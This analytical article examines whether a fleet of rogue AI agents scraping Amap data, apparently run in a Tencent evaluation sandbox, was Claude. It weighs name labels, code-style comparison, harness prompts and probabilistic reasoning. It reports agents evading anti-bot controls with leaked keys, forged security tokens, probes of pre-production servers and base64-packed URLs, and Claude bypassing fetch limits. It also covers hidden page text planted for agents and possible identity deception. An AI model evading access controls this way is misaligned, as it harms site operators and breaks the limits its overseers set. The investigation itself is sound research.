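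Copying between runs is a bigger problem for anyone using the labels as evidence. The reused programs that Perez and colleagues found were already public on urlquery. To read its result from a page title, an agent had to look at urlquery's public report, so it was already on the site where other agents' programs were. If it copied a program with "claude" in a tag, the label would at best identify the model that wrote the original.

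A tag could pass from one run to another in a borrowed program, and the best illustration comes from just after the period of the count. When the fleet resumed on 5 October, its first new program was a near-copy of one that had obtained an answer the day before. At 13:51 UTC, programs about Beijing Wildlife Park began sending results to an inbox that the fleet had already used for another place. Each run dealt with one place, so this was probably a different run, and it may have got the inbox's address from a borrowed program. An outsider had posted a note to the same inbox ten hours earlier, so the address could evidently be found.

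The agents may instead have received the address from a common source. Eicher and colleagues observe that the agents seem to share inputs. Agents with the same instructions or files could produce matching details without seeing each other's programs.

Similar code is weak evidence of copying in any case. 观察者网 reports that of the 426 programs the researchers analysed, about 190 mention Alibaba's anti-bot library and 182 mention the security token. The agents all faced the same obstacle, and models of the same kind will often try to get past it in the same way. Shared details with no function are much stronger evidence. If two programs share an odd variable name, a leftover comment or the inbox of a run about a different zoo, one of them probably comes from the other, or both come from a third.

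If copying between runs produced most of the "claude" labels, the labelled programs should fall into a few families, each derived from one early program. Each later program should have appeared after urlquery published the one it resembles. The label should also tend to appear with other details left over from the earlier program, such as an old inbox address or an out-of-date tag. If the agents wrote the name independently, it should appear in programs that otherwise have little in common, including some that resemble no earlier published program.

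The Chinese dates in the tags are weak evidence against wholesale copying, because they suggest that the agents wrote or updated at least the dates themselves. But the dated tags may not be the ones containing "claude", and an agent could easily change the date in a copied tag and leave the name.

Copying should also make the label more common over time, as more labelled programs become available to borrow. The number of labels rose from at most nine before 4 October to 202 on that day, but the fleet's total activity rose too. There were at least 72 reports between the first label and the end of 3 October, so even if all nine of the other labels belong to that period, they make up no more than one report in eight. On 4 October the share was one in nine. The label could have spread by copying or just kept pace with the number of runs. If some of the nine were from 5 October, the earlier share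 was lower and a rise is more plausible. With numbers this small, the daily totals can't show which happened. That would require comparing the labelled programs in the order they appeared.

Copying also does not explain where the first label came from. Before 28 September, urlquery had only one recent scan of an Amap place page, and it was untagged, so the first agent to write "claude" probably did not copy the label from an earlier Amap program there. It may have copied it from code written for something else. The agents did reuse other people's material. 观察者网 mentions seven scan reports containing credentials for Amap's data service, some from public tutorials and others from a company's public code repository. Other agents had also used urlquery before this fleet arrived. It is therefore possible that the label originally came from a program the real Claude wrote for someone else.

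Reuse within runs probably accounts for many of the 211 labels, and copying between runs probably accounts for some. Borrowed code is a much less natural explanation for the replies of 7 October, when agents answered the researchers' questions in ordinary sentences and some said they were Claude.

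## What the agents said when asked which model they were

On 7 October 2026, the Swarmchasers began exchanging messages with agents that were still working on questions about Amap. They got the idea from a message that Eicher and colleagues noticed in one of the fleet's inboxes after publishing their preliminary report. The message seemed to show that the agents knew about the report. According to 钛媒体, it was a comment in a piece of code and used the word "fleet", the researchers' own name for the group. The team couldn't be sure who wrote it. An outsider had already posted a note about the report to one of the inboxes on 5 October, so another outsider could have written this message.

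In response, the researchers added text to the report's web page that was hidden from human readers but visible to agents that fetched the page. The text offered a free service for looking up data on the web, and promised to forward requests to an AI agent that could operate a computer. The researchers actually ran the service themselves, together with a Claude agent, and used it to question whoever wrote in. As far as they know, no outsider had communicated with a running fleet of rogue agents before.

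Accounts differ on how quickly this worked. DoNews dates both the added text and the first message to 7 October, and says ten messages had arrived by the next morning. FintecDaily also reports ten messages overnight, but 钛媒体 says the first request came on the third night.

The agents were looking for Amap's entrance data for places such as Chengdu Zoo and Beijing World Park. FintecDaily describes one that asked about Mochou Lake Park, waited 45 minutes without a reply, and then got the data from a saved copy. So at least some agents were in the middle of a task when the researchers started asking who they were.

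### The answers

The exchange that Eicher and colleagues print in their introduction was in Chinese. At 22:21 UTC on 7 October, the researchers asked an agent which model it was and whether it was communicating with other agents. Almost seven minutes later, it replied that it was an automated research agent, that its operator was only checking how many entrance tags Amap shows for a scenic spot, and that this involved nothing sensitive. It did not name a model or mention other agents.

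At 23:50 the researchers thanked the agent, sent results for three points it wanted checked, and asked about its environment. They suggested commands it could run and told it to remove any passwords or keys from the output. The agent again took about seven minutes. It confirmed there were six tags and said its task was complete. It also said it was running in Tencent's hysandbox, behind a proxy that intercepted its traffic. It declined to give details of its processes or network for security reasons.

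One of the suggested commands, "ps aux", lists the programs running on a machine. Its output might have been more useful than an agent's answer about which model it was. If Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was running inside the sandbox, it would probably have been on the list. Its absence would have been weaker evidence, because the software that directs an agent can run on one machine and send only the commands to another.

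DoNews says that some other agents called themselves Claude and that some said they were running in Claude Code. 钛媒体 reports the same mixture. Neither outlet says how many agents gave each answer, and the Chinese word 钛媒体 uses for "some" can mean just one. The ten messages may also have come from fewer than ten agents, since the agent in the printed exchange wrote at least twice. It's safest to assume only that at least one agent claimed to be Claude, at least one mentioned Claude Code, and at least one named no model when asked.

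FintecDaily writes that the agents insisted they were Claude, which is a stronger claim than the other accounts make and does not fit the printed exchange. It also calls the false identity a strategic disguise. If the agents were trying to hide their origin, they did it poorly, because the agent in the printed exchange withheld the name of its model but volunteered the name of Tencent's sandbox, which revealed far more about its operator.

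The agents also disagreed about what they were doing. DoNews says that some thought they were in an evaluation or benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), while others thought they were answering a user's question. All of them knew they were in a sandbox. FintecDaily also reports that they knew this but disagreed about the purpose of their work.

The agents disagreed about the purpose of their task, so they were most likely guessing it from the style of the question. If their instructions had explained the purpose, they would probably have agreed. An agent can notice that it is in a sandbox, for example because its internet access is restricted, but it can't observe why somebody set the task. An agent that guesses its purpose when a stranger asks may also guess its name.

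DoNews adds that the agents said more when the researchers wrote in Chinese and offered help, but mostly refused to run particular commands. Writing in Chinese may have helped get replies, but those replies are less useful for identifying a model, because the real Claude has given several wrong names for itself in Chinese. The reply that named no model is therefore weak evidence that the agent wasn't Claude. The agent may also have been told not to name its model, or have thought a data service needed a description of its task.

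### How a harness can supply the name

An agent can give a wrong name that it didn't learn in training, because the software around it can supply the name. Developers call this software a harness. It gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions the model requests, and sends back the results. Claude Code, which the software developer Simon Willison describes as Anthropic's "terminal coding agent", is a harness that lets Claude use tools repeatedly on a person's own computer.

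Claude Code runs separately from the model, sending a request at each step to a server where the model runs. The request includes the system prompt, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and a field naming the model that should answer. The server sends back text or a request to use a tool. Another company can build a server that accepts requests in the same format and passes them to its own model. A user can then point Claude Code to that server instead of Anthropic's without having to change anything else.

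The system prompt also stays the same. If it begins with "You are Claude Code" and someone connects the harness to a GLM model, GLM receives that sentence before every step of its work. When a stranger asks which model it is, that sentence is the most relevant text in its context, so it may well answer that it is Claude. It could also say, correctly, that it is running in Claude Code.

DoNews reports that the researchers themselves raised this possibility. It would require someone to run another company's model in a harness made for Claude, which is not unusual. In April 2026, months before the Amap runs, The New Claw Times reported that Alibaba had released Qwen3.6-Plus with "native compatibility" with Anthropic's Claude Code and two other agent programs, OpenClaw and Cline.

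That doesn't show that the Amap agents ran in Claude Code. Zhipu and Moonshot have their own coding harnesses, ZCode and Kimi Code CLI, so someone who wanted to run GLM or Kimi had other options. But Tencent said the agents were evaluating third-party models, according to the Straits Times, and a tester comparing models has a good reason to run them all in one harness. Otherwise the tester would not know whether a better score came from the model or from the software around it.

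The harness explanation fits the replies about Claude Code particularly well, because a model that had only picked up a wrong name from its training text would be more likely to answer "I am Claude" than to name the program it was running in. But such a model could also reasonably have inferred that it was in Claude Code, since it was running commands and Claude Code is Claude's best-known harness for that.

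The explanation also fits the press accounts, none of which mentions an agent calling itself GLM, Hunyuan or ChatGPT. If a model with no name in its instructions called itself Claude 40% of the time, as Kimi K3 did in one test in July, and otherwise used its own name, the chance that three agents would all say "Claude" would be only about 6%. The chance would be much higher with "You are Claude Code" in the instructions. This is weak evidence, because as few as two agents may have named a model, and journalists may have left out less interesting answers.

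Under this explanation, agents with the same instructions can still give different answers. A model that has read "You are Claude Code" may shorten it to "Claude", mention the harness, or describe itself by its task. Agents naming three different companies would be much harder to explain.

Some evidence suggests that the instructions shaped the agents' replies in other ways. Several agents repeatedly said that they were only checking public data and would not touch anything sensitive, and the researchers suspected that this wording came from a system prompt. 钛媒体 says they asked Tencent about it. I would expect any agent asking a stranger for a favour to offer similar reassurance, especially if it had just read a report about its misbehaviour, but the repetition suggests a common source.

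If the harness did supply the name, the answers are almost no evidence of which model was running. Claude in Claude Code would say "Claude" nearly every time. Suppose another model with the same instructions would say it nine times out of ten, which is how most models behaved in the July tests when a single line told them they were someone else. One such answer then raises the odds that the model is Claude by a factor of only about 1.1. An agent's claim to be running in Claude Code is better evidence about the harness than about the model.

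### A wrong identifier

A name can also be wrong in a field that isn't part of the model's input, such as the one in each request that specifies which model to use. A server that imitates Anthropic's may accept a request for a Claude model and answer it with its own model, so that the user doesn't have to change the harness's settings. The user's logs will then record "claude" beside work that GLM did. This also happens if someone copies a configuration file from an earlier project and forgets to change the model name.

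This is a misconfigured identifier. Unlike a name in the system prompt, it has nothing to do with what the model believes, so the model could correctly answer "I am GLM" while every log entry was labelled "claude".

A misconfigured identifier can't by itself explain the replies of 7 October, because the agents were answering questions in sentences, and a field that the model never sees would not change what it writes. A misconfigured identifier could explain some of the written labels if a template filled in the name automatically in the agents' tags. But a template would normally put the same word in the same position every time, and DoNews says that only about 19% of the tags contained "claude", so the wrong setting would have to have affected a minority of the runs.

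The two mistakes can also combine. Some harnesses copy the name of the selected model into the system prompt. If a tester left a Claude model selected but sent the requests to another company's server, the prompt would give that company's model the wrong name, which it could repeat. The agent might well then give an exact version number, which models can rarely do unless they have been given one. The press accounts of the replies mention only "Claude" and "Claude Code", not a version number.

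### Whether the report influenced the answers

The agents found the mailbox through a page about themselves, and that page already discussed the "claude" labels. Perez and colleagues listed the 211 labelled reports among their key findings and argued in one section that the fleet was "almost certainly not Claude". An agent that had just read this had seen the name Claude linked to agents doing exactly its kind of work.

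The page could have made agents more or less likely to say "Claude". An agent that believed the report's conclusion should have said that it was Hy4 or GLM, the report's two closest matches, or at least that it was not Claude. The press accounts mention no such answer. If the page made agents more likely to say "Claude", it must have done so by repeating the name, even though the report argued that they were not Claude. Some agents may not have seen that argument, because many tools for fetching web pages give the model only an extract or a summary.

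The page also isn't needed to explain why agents used the name, because the first label appeared four days before the report. Its key findings don't mention Claude Code, so the agents that said they were running in it probably got that elsewhere.

The agent that described its sandbox also said that the proxy intercepts traffic, which the key findings don't mention. It may have noticed this itself. It could also have inferred it from the report, because a proxy normally has to decrypt a secure request before adding a header.

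The Claude agent that helped run the service may also have influenced the answers. If it introduced itself as Claude, another model might have copied the introduction or agreed that it was Claude too. The printed question doesn't suggest an answer, but all the messages on the researchers' side are labelled "us", so readers can't tell which ones Claude wrote. Even a message that never mentioned Claude could have had a small effect if it was written in Claude's style, since models associate that style with the name. The Claude agent couldn't have influenced an agent that called itself Claude in its first request, before the service had replied, though the page still could have.

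### Whether all the writers belonged to the fleet

Any agent that fetched the page could read the hidden text, including an assistant whose owner had asked it to summarise the report. Such an assistant could really be Claude, running in Claude Code, with no connection to Tencent.

Some of the replies are what a reader's own assistant ought to say. DoNews says that several agents the researchers had assigned to the fleet firmly denied belonging to it, and 钛媒体 quotes one as saying, "I am a single session, not the fleet you are investigating." Chengdu Zoo and Beijing World Park, the two places 钛媒体 mentions in the requests, also appear in the preliminary report as places where a run had found the answer. A curious reader trying out the service might have picked them for that reason.

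A member of the fleet could have given the same denial honestly. The researchers found no communication between runs, so each agent would have experienced its work as a single session and had no way of knowing about the others. Perez and colleagues had published the shares for World Park, so a fleet agent searching for them could have found the report and then asked the service to confirm them. This would explain why the agents described their task as checking a data point rather than finding one.

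Most of the agents that replied probably belonged to the fleet, because an assistant summarising an article has little reason to ask how many people use a zoo's north gate. But with so few replies, one or two outsiders could account for all the mentions of Claude Code. The IP address each message came from would be much better evidence of who sent it than the agent's description of itself.

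## The researchers' case that the model was not Claude

The Swarmchasers published two assessments of whether the agents were Claude. On 4 October 2026, Perez and colleagues wrote that the fleet was "almost certainly not Claude". Ten days later, Eicher and colleagues wrote that agents sometimes identified themselves as Claude but were "likely mistaken".

The full report's verdict is more cautious than the preliminary report's. It also covers only the agents that called themselves Claude, while the earlier verdict covered the whole fleet. If somebody had been testing several models at once, most of the fleet could have been GLM and the few agents that called themselves Claude could still have been right.

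According to 钛媒体, the team posted its first verdict in a preliminary report the day after it traced the inboxes to Tencent Cloud, so the comparison of code can't have taken much more than a day.

By 14 October the researchers had learned several things that gave them reason to be less certain. Their tests of how models use the name Claude showed that the real Claude does sometimes write it in tags. A person close to Tencent had told them that the agents did not run on Hunyuan models, which would rule out one of the two best matches for the code. Anthropic had published a report on 9 October about Claude getting around access limits. But the researchers had also thought of a simple reason another model might use the name, which was that the harness told it "You are Claude Code".

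### The comparison of code

The early verdict was based mainly on the agents' programs. In their key findings, Perez and colleagues say that the code matches Tencent's Hy4 and Zhipu's GLM and does not match Claude, but they give no figure there for how close the match was. FintecDaily describes the method as a comparison of code features, which it does not list, and says that the style was closer to Hunyuan and GLM.

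Comparisons of this kind work because programmers and models have habits that do not affect what a program does, such as naming a variable "result" rather than "res", or explaining every step in a comment. To identify an unknown author, a researcher can give each candidate model the same task many times, count how often each habit appears in its programs, and see which candidate's counts are closest to those in the unknown programs.

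The researchers eventually analysed 426 programs written by the fleet, though many were probably revisions of one another. The number of runs is unknown, but if there were 60, for example, and each had revised one program about seven times, a habit that appeared in 70 programs might reflect only ten separate choices. The number of samples from the candidate models matters just as much. If Claude wrote ten sample programs and none had a certain habit, the habit could still appear in a quarter of Claude's programs.

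The task also shaped the code, because the agents had to fit each program into a web address. 字母AI's *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了*, a column published by 钛媒体, explains that they converted the program to base64 (a way of writing any data with ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols) and put the result into an address at httpbin.org, a public testing site that turned it back into a web page for urlquery's browser. Base64 makes text about a third longer, and very long addresses often fail, so any model would have had a reason to use short names and skip the comments. A fair comparison would therefore have to give Claude the same tools and length limit, because otherwise some of the difference between its programs and the fleet's would come from having to fit the code into an address.

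If the agents were running on a model that the researchers did not test, the comparison would also still have matched them to the tested model with the most similar writing. Claude is a family of models, so a mismatch with one version is weaker evidence against the others.

Two companies' models matched, which suggests that the method could not separate them very well. The match is unlikely to come from the models' architecture, even though Tencent's own description of the model, *Hy4 preview*, says that its architecture was inspired by DeepSeek and GLM. That passage is about the attention module, the part of a model that determines which earlier words matter for the next one. How a model names variables depends mostly on the text it was trained on, so two models with quite different designs can learn the same naming patterns from similar text.

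If the person close to Tencent was right, the match with Hy4 was false. That would weaken the case that the model was not Claude only slightly if GLM and Hy4 write similar programs and the agents were running on GLM. It would weaken the case more if the method was generally matching programs to the wrong models.

### Models that learn from each other

Training on other models' output makes coding styles harder to tell apart. The Information's *Tencent's New Model Shows Improvement, Partly Thanks to Anthropic* reports, citing two people with direct knowledge and Tencent's internal memos, that Tencent employees used Claude to help evaluate and fine-tune Hy3, an earlier Hunyuan model. The article does not establish that they trained Hy3 on Claude's answers. If they did, Hy3 and its successors could have picked up some of Claude's coding habits.

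This problem weakens the case that the agents were Claude more than the case that they weren't. If the programs had looked like Claude's, they could have come from Claude or from any model that had learned from it. But other models learning from Claude doesn't change how Claude itself writes code. Code that clearly differs from Claude's is therefore still good evidence that the agents weren't Claude, provided that the samples were large enough and the conditions were the same.

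### The tests in the full report

Eicher and colleagues found that the real Claude writes its name in tags if it has already used the name in the same conversation. Taken alone, this makes Claude a more plausible author of the labels.

An agent looking up the entrances of a zoo has little reason to give its name, but it might if a website asked automated visitors to identify themselves, or if it wrote a note to itself about who was doing the work. If the labels came from Claude, each labelled run should contain an earlier point at which the agent used its name, and most tags before that point should not include the name.

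Another model might follow the same pattern. Language models tend to reuse words already in the conversation, so a GLM agent that has said "I am Claude" may well write "claude" in its tags. To distinguish Claude from GLM, the researchers would need to give GLM the same test after it had called itself Claude. If GLM behaved the same way, the test would explain how the labels arose but wouldn't help identify the model.

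The full report also examines which models call themselves Claude. According to 字母AI's summary, some models other than Claude also do so, but the summary names none of them and gives no rates. In the July tests described earlier, Kimi K3 sometimes called itself Claude when asked directly, but a model that does this might rarely write the name in a tag while working on something else.

The most useful test would copy the fleet's situation as closely as possible. It would give Claude, GLM and the other candidates questions about Amap, with the same harness and blocked pages, and count how often each wrote "claude" in a tag. Those rates could be compared with the fleet's, which 字母AI puts at about 19% of tags. A model that never wrote the word, or wrote it every time, would be a poor match under those instructions. The test would need several sets of instructions, because a single line naming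 the model could change the result completely.

### How much the labels should count

A "claude" label is evidence for Claude only if Claude is more likely to leave one than the other candidates are. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the labels if the model was Claude, divided by their probability if it was another model. Multiplying the starting odds of Claude against that other model by this ratio gives the new odds.

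The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before seeing any labels, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the fleet runs on Claude, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a fleet running on Claude would leave some "claude" labels 60% of the time, and a fleet running on another model would do so 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so seeing the labels raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. Claude is now two and a half times as likely as before, but the fleet still probably runs on another model.

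The next table shows how the answer changes with the starting probability and the other model's behaviour. The numbers are again invented, and Claude's rate stays at 60%.

| How often a fleet on another model would leave "claude" labels | Likelihood ratio | Result from a start of 1% | Result from a start of 10% | Result from a start of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 3 | 3% | 25% | 75% |
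| 2% | 30 | 23% | 77% | 97% |

The top row shows the case where the harness gives every model the name Claude, so the labels make no difference. The bottom row is closer to what a reader might first assume from the label, that other models almost never use Claude's name. Measurements from the past year make that assumption hard to defend for models in general, although it could still be true of a particular model.

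The example counts all the labels as one observation. If GLM had read "You are Claude Code" at the start of every run, that sentence could have produced all the labels, and the two-hundredth would add almost nothing to the first. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the odds by three for each of the 211 labelled reports, which would make Claude a practical certainty. For the same reason, it would be wrong to treat each of the many unlabelled reports as separate evidence against Claude.

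The starting probability that the model was Claude is hard to set. Anthropic does not offer its models to companies in China, which should lower it. But Tencent employees seem to have used Claude anyway while working on Hy3, and someone comparing models would have good reason to include Claude as one of the best.

Chinese models were easier to get, and Tencent was already comparing itself with them. It released Hy4 preview on 28 August, a month before the first scans of Amap. The News International's *Tencent's Hy4 AI model beats rivals in coding tests* (2026) reports that in Tencent's own blind evaluation, 163 experts judged work on 203 engineering tasks. Hy4 scored 2.99 out of 4, Kimi K3 2.94 and GLM-5.3 2.92. So it would be quite ordinary for Tencent to run GLM in a sandbox. Anyone could also download Hy4, so even a perfect match with its coding style would not by itself have shown that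 Tencent was the operator.

### Combining the labels with the code

The same calculation can include the code comparison. In the invented example, the labels brought the odds on Claude to 1 to 3. If the mismatch in coding style is 30 times as likely when the model is not Claude, the odds fall to 1 to 90, or about 1%, and "almost certainly not Claude" is a fair description. If small samples, the packing of the programs and shared training data reduce that factor to 3, the odds are 1 to 9, or 10%, which is closer to "likely mistaken". People who read the labels the same way could therefore hold either view, depending on how much they trusted the code comparison.

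The claim that the agents did not run on Hunyuan also makes Claude more likely, even though it does not mention Claude. Suppose someone assigns a 60% probability to Hy4, 30% to GLM or another outside model, and 10% to Claude. If they fully accept the claim, Hy4 drops to zero and the other probabilities rise in proportion, to 75% for GLM or another outside model and 25% for Claude.

From that new starting probability, the labels raise the chance that the model was Claude to 50%. The strong version of the code evidence then lowers it to about 3%, but the weak version lowers it only to 25%. Ruling out Hy4 therefore makes the verdict depend more on a comparison that, if the claim is true, has already produced one false match.

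These calculations leave out the replies of 7 October. Including them would change the results little. If the harness supplied the name, almost any model would have given that name.

### A fleet with several models

The calculation so far assumes that every agent ran on the same model. But evaluations often compare several models, usually on the same questions in the same sandbox, and from outside those runs could look like a single fleet of agents.

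If Claude were one of ten models, about a tenth of the runs would be Claude's, which is close to the share of reports labelled "claude". This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the real Claude would not label every report. If it labelled only half of them, it would have had to produce a fifth of the total. Still, a small group of real Claude agents would fit the counts reasonably well.

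A comparison that pooled all the programs could easily miss such a group. If nine tenths of the code came from GLM and similar models, the average style would look like theirs. In their key findings, Perez and colleagues give the number of labelled reports and the result of the code comparison in the same line, but do not say there whether they compared the labelled programs separately.

The best check with public material would be to compare the small coding habits in the labelled and unlabelled programs. If the habits match, the same model probably wrote both, and there was no separate group of Claude agents. If the labelled programs have distinct habits, the next step is to see whether those resemble Claude's. The researchers would have to leave out programs that agents had copied from earlier runs, since the copies would carry the original writer's style along with the label.

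Which places the labels are on could also be evidence. A tester who wanted a fair comparison would give every model the same places, so labels from a Claude agent should be spread fairly evenly over them. This is possible with the 202 labelled reports and 213 places there were on 4 October. If most of the labels turned out to be on a couple of dozen places, a few persistent runs would be a better explanation.

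### Claude also works around access limits

The agents' persistence after Amap blocked them does not rule out Claude, even though Anthropic is known for its work on safety. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and others in which it used URL shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool. Claude also ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw and submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

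Some of this is very similar to what happened with Amap. According to 字母AI, Claude took an access token from a configuration file that a website had sent to the browser, and used it to get data that should have cost money. It also used short web addresses to get around a limit on address length. The Amap agents also tried to get tokens, and used web addresses to get around the limits of their own tools.

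Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and rates them as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Some of the cases involved the websites of American government agencies.

字母AI nevertheless argues that the agents differ in character, with those from OpenAI and Anthropic attacking obstacles while the agents at Tencent worked around them and asked for help. If true, this would be evidence that the model was not Claude, but the column's main example of Claude's aggression comes from cybersecurity evaluations, where attacking systems is part of the task. An agent asked to look up a zoo entrance will probably behave more mildly whichever model it runs on.

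The Amap agents were not very mild either. Some used leaked keys, and 观察者网 counts 57 scan reports in which programs tried to reach four of Alibaba's development or pre-production servers. These attempts involved 30 places. The researchers could not tell whether the servers gave any useful response.

Several companies' models have now done similar things when a website blocked them, so the behaviour is little evidence for or against the agents being Claude.

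### Whether the name was a disguise

Press accounts of the name range from cautious to accusatory. Downing put the labels in the Tom's Hardware headline and said just below it that the proxy's name pointed to Tencent's Hunyuan models, so a reader who stopped there would have seen clues to two different companies. 凤凰网科技 stays closest to the researchers, reporting that they consider the agents' claims about which model they ran on unreliable. 钛媒体 calls the agents' identities a complete muddle.

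字母AI lists the name Claude as an example of the agents making things up, but later mentions that their harness may have told them they were Claude Code, in which case they were repeating their instructions rather than making the name up.

FintecDaily goes furthest, accusing the agents of actively lying because they called themselves Claude while their code looked like Hunyuan's and GLM's. Even if the code comparison was right, it would show only that the name was wrong. To lie, an agent would also have to believe it was some other model and use Claude's name to mislead someone.

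It's not clear whom the labels could have misled. Most of them were tags on urlquery, a site for security researchers, and when the first one appeared there was no sign that anyone was watching the fleet. The agents did have a reason to mislead Amap, which was trying to keep automated visitors out. Some of their programs tried to intercept or construct the security tokens that Amap expects from a normal browser. But labelling their work with the name of a famous AI model would not have helped the agents pass for people using browsers.

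A deliberate disguise should also have been more thorough. Most of the tags didn't include the name "claude", and agents that had agreed on a false identity, or been told to use one, would probably all have given it when the researchers asked.

The agents also left the name of Tencent's sandbox visible, though this is weaker evidence about their intentions than it seems. The proxy added its own name to the requests, and the agents may not have known this. The agent that named the sandbox on 7 October may have been repeating the preliminary report, but an agent pretending to belong to someone else would have done better not to mention the sandbox.

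The operator could in principle have planted the name "claude" to make Anthropic look responsible. If so, the sandbox's name is much better evidence, because whoever set up the proxy chose what it was called and could have changed it. An operator trying to frame Anthropic would be unlikely to use a name that also appears on a Tencent certificate, or to put the false name on only a fifth of the tags. The fleet's new inboxes still came from Tencent Cloud after the preliminary report came out.

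A more limited deception is harder to rule out for the replies of 7 October. An agent asking a stranger for help might have thought that a well-known name would make the stranger more willing, or might have used one to avoid giving its own. But this would not explain the labels from the week before, when there was no stranger to persuade. A mistaken identity or a name in the instructions would explain both the labels and the replies. The agents' private reasoning could settle the matter, because a model that had decided to pose as Claude might well have written down why. Only the operator would have those records.

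## Tencent's account of the models under test

Before publishing their full report on 14 October 2026, the Swarmchasers sent Tencent questions about the agents. 观察者网 says they had received no formal reply by publication. They did have an informal account from a person close to Tencent with direct knowledge of the project.

According to this person, the agents belonged to a temporary study by a Tencent research team that evaluates models. The study mainly tested how well other companies' AI models browse the web and answer questions. The team is separate from the one that develops Hunyuan, and the agents were not built on Hunyuan models. The person also said that the study had ended and that an internal review had found no sign that the agents acted together against any particular platform or broke into outside systems.

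Tencent's account fits what outsiders could see. The questions about gates look like test questions, and the sandbox had also handled work unrelated to Amap, so a team outside Hunyuan could well have been using a sandbox with Hunyuan's initials. The last recorded activity was on 8 October, four days after the preliminary report. The team may have finished its test, or someone may have stopped it.

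On 15 October, 岳 reported that an unnamed source familiar with the matter had confirmed the account to National Business Daily. The source said the agents had done nothing unusual, had simply tried every possible way to finish their task, and had not attempted any hacking. That description is generous, since the agents used a company's leaked key and tried to reach Alibaba's pre-production servers. Tencent didn't go as far when it spoke publicly the next day.

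### The statement of 16 October

Tencent responded in a post on X by Hunyuan, its AI unit. The Straits Times reports that Hunyuan attributed the activity to an evaluation of third-party models, denied that its own models were the source, and said a review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. Tencent said it took the findings very seriously and was strengthening its network access controls and agent monitoring. This appears to be the first time a major Chinese company has acknowledged an incident involving rogue agents.

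*Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (Amir, 2026), a TechRadar article, takes its headline from the English wording of the statement. The Chinese versions differ from it and from each other. 凤凰网科技 credits the statement to Tencent Cloud and reports that Tencent called the incident an accident (意外). The Chinese word can also mean "unexpected", and *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息* (韦, 2026), a Beijing News report, applies it only to the agents' browsing. Tencent probably called the browsing unintended, which is a narrower claim than calling the whole incident an accident.

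韦 also writes that the activity came from an evaluation of third-party models and "not Tencent Cloud", while Reuters reports "not Hunyuan models". 韦's version is probably a slip, because Tencent Cloud servers had created the agents' inboxes and 凤凰网科技 also reports that the denial was about Hunyuan. But someone who read only the Beijing News would not have learned that Tencent had denied the models were Hunyuan, which is the part of the statement that matters most for identifying the model.

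The press reports give no details of the new controls. Blocking Amap at the sandbox's proxy would not have stopped most of this activity, because the agents sent their programs to urlquery and urlquery's browser contacted Amap. A short list of approved websites would have stopped it, but would also make it hard to test how well a model browses the web. Monitoring looks more practical, since an alert when one agent submits its tenth program to a security scanner would have caught many of these runs early.

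Alibaba declined to comment to Reuters. It may know whether its pre-production servers gave the agents anything useful, but it is less likely to know which model the agents ran on, because so many of the requests came from urlquery's browser. Anthropic and Zhipu do not appear to have commented publicly on the fleet, and Tencent does not appear to have named the models since.

### How far to trust the account

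The most believable part of Tencent's account is that the agents were its own, because this was embarrassing to admit and the researchers had already traced the sandbox to Tencent's domain. The denial about Hunyuan is less believable because Tencent had an obvious interest in making it. Tencent had released Hy4 preview seven weeks earlier, and the preliminary report had named Hy4 as one of the two best matches for the agents' code.

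The insider, the newspaper's source and the company agree, but they may not be independent. All three could be relying on the same internal review, and the two unnamed sources could be the same person. The company's public statement closely repeats the insider's main points, which makes it unlikely that the insider was an impostor but doesn't show that what the insider said was true.

Outsiders can check some of the review's findings. Eicher and colleagues also found no evidence that the agents coordinated. Ethan Elasky, a leader of the Swarmchasers' project, agreed that the agents did not seem to have broken into other systems, according to 岳, and said the incident was far smaller than the attack on Hugging Face. The claim about deliberate targeting is harder to assess because the questions were specifically about Amap's users, so whoever wrote them must have expected the agents to look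 for Amap's data. Tencent presumably meant that nobody had set out to harm Amap or collect its data in bulk.

None of this shows which models the agents ran on. Tencent has published no logs and no list of the models it tested. Because it left the models unnamed, no other company had a reason to contradict it. If Tencent had named GLM and run it on Zhipu's servers, Zhipu could have checked its records for the requests.

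Even an only moderately trustworthy denial should change the probabilities. The earlier discussion of the code started from invented probabilities of 60% for Hy4, 30% for GLM or another outside model, and 10% for Claude. Suppose Tencent would certainly have denied using Hunyuan if the denial was true, and would have done so 30% of the time if it was false. Hy4 then falls to 31%, while GLM or another outside model rises to 52% and Claude to 17%. Someone who fully believed the denial would put Claude at 25%, so the result for Claude doesn't depend very heavily on how honest Tencent was.

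Tencent's silence about which models it tested is weak evidence of whether Claude was one of them. Naming Claude would have meant admitting to a breach of Anthropic's rules, but Tencent also had little to gain from blaming another company for its own test if the models were all Chinese.

### What "third-party models" leaves open

Tencent's account conflicts with the similarity between the agents' code and Hy4's, unless another company had built a model from Hy4. An evaluator might call that a third-party model, and it would probably write code much as Hy4 does. But this explanation contradicts the insider, who said that the agents were not built on Hunyuan models at all.

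GLM remains a good candidate, as does any outside model that the researchers didn't compare with the agents' programs. GLM is a third-party model to Tencent, and it was the other match for the code.

The account also makes it more plausible that the harness supplied the name, since a team testing models from several developers is likely to run them all in the same harness. It has little bearing on whether agents copied the label from one another's programs.

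Claude is also a third-party model, so the statement does not exclude it. Tencent spoke of models in the plural, which makes it more likely that a few agents ran on Claude and the rest on something else. The press reports of the statement don't mention the "claude" labels. The Straits Times cites the incident alongside research showing that Chinese agents can misrepresent their identity, but any agents that ran on Claude identified themselves correctly.

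The agents could also have been real Claude, helping with the test instead of taking it. Reuters describes them as "used to evaluate third-party models", which could mean this. A test like this needs an answer key, and one way to make one is to have a trusted model look up the answers first. The agent that wrote to the researchers on 7 October said that its operator was verifying a data point, so it may have been checking an answer key. The Information reported that Tencent employees had used Claude for similar work, to help them evaluate and fine-tune Hy3.

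Most of the agents were probably not doing this. The insider said that the study tested the models' browsing, and 观察者网 describes the agents as the ones under evaluation. An evaluator could also make an answer key more easily by asking a person to open Amap in an ordinary browser. But Claude could have helped in smaller ways, such as writing the instructions or a sample program that the other models received. The agents could then have picked up the word "claude" from a file that Claude wrote, even if Claude was running none of them.

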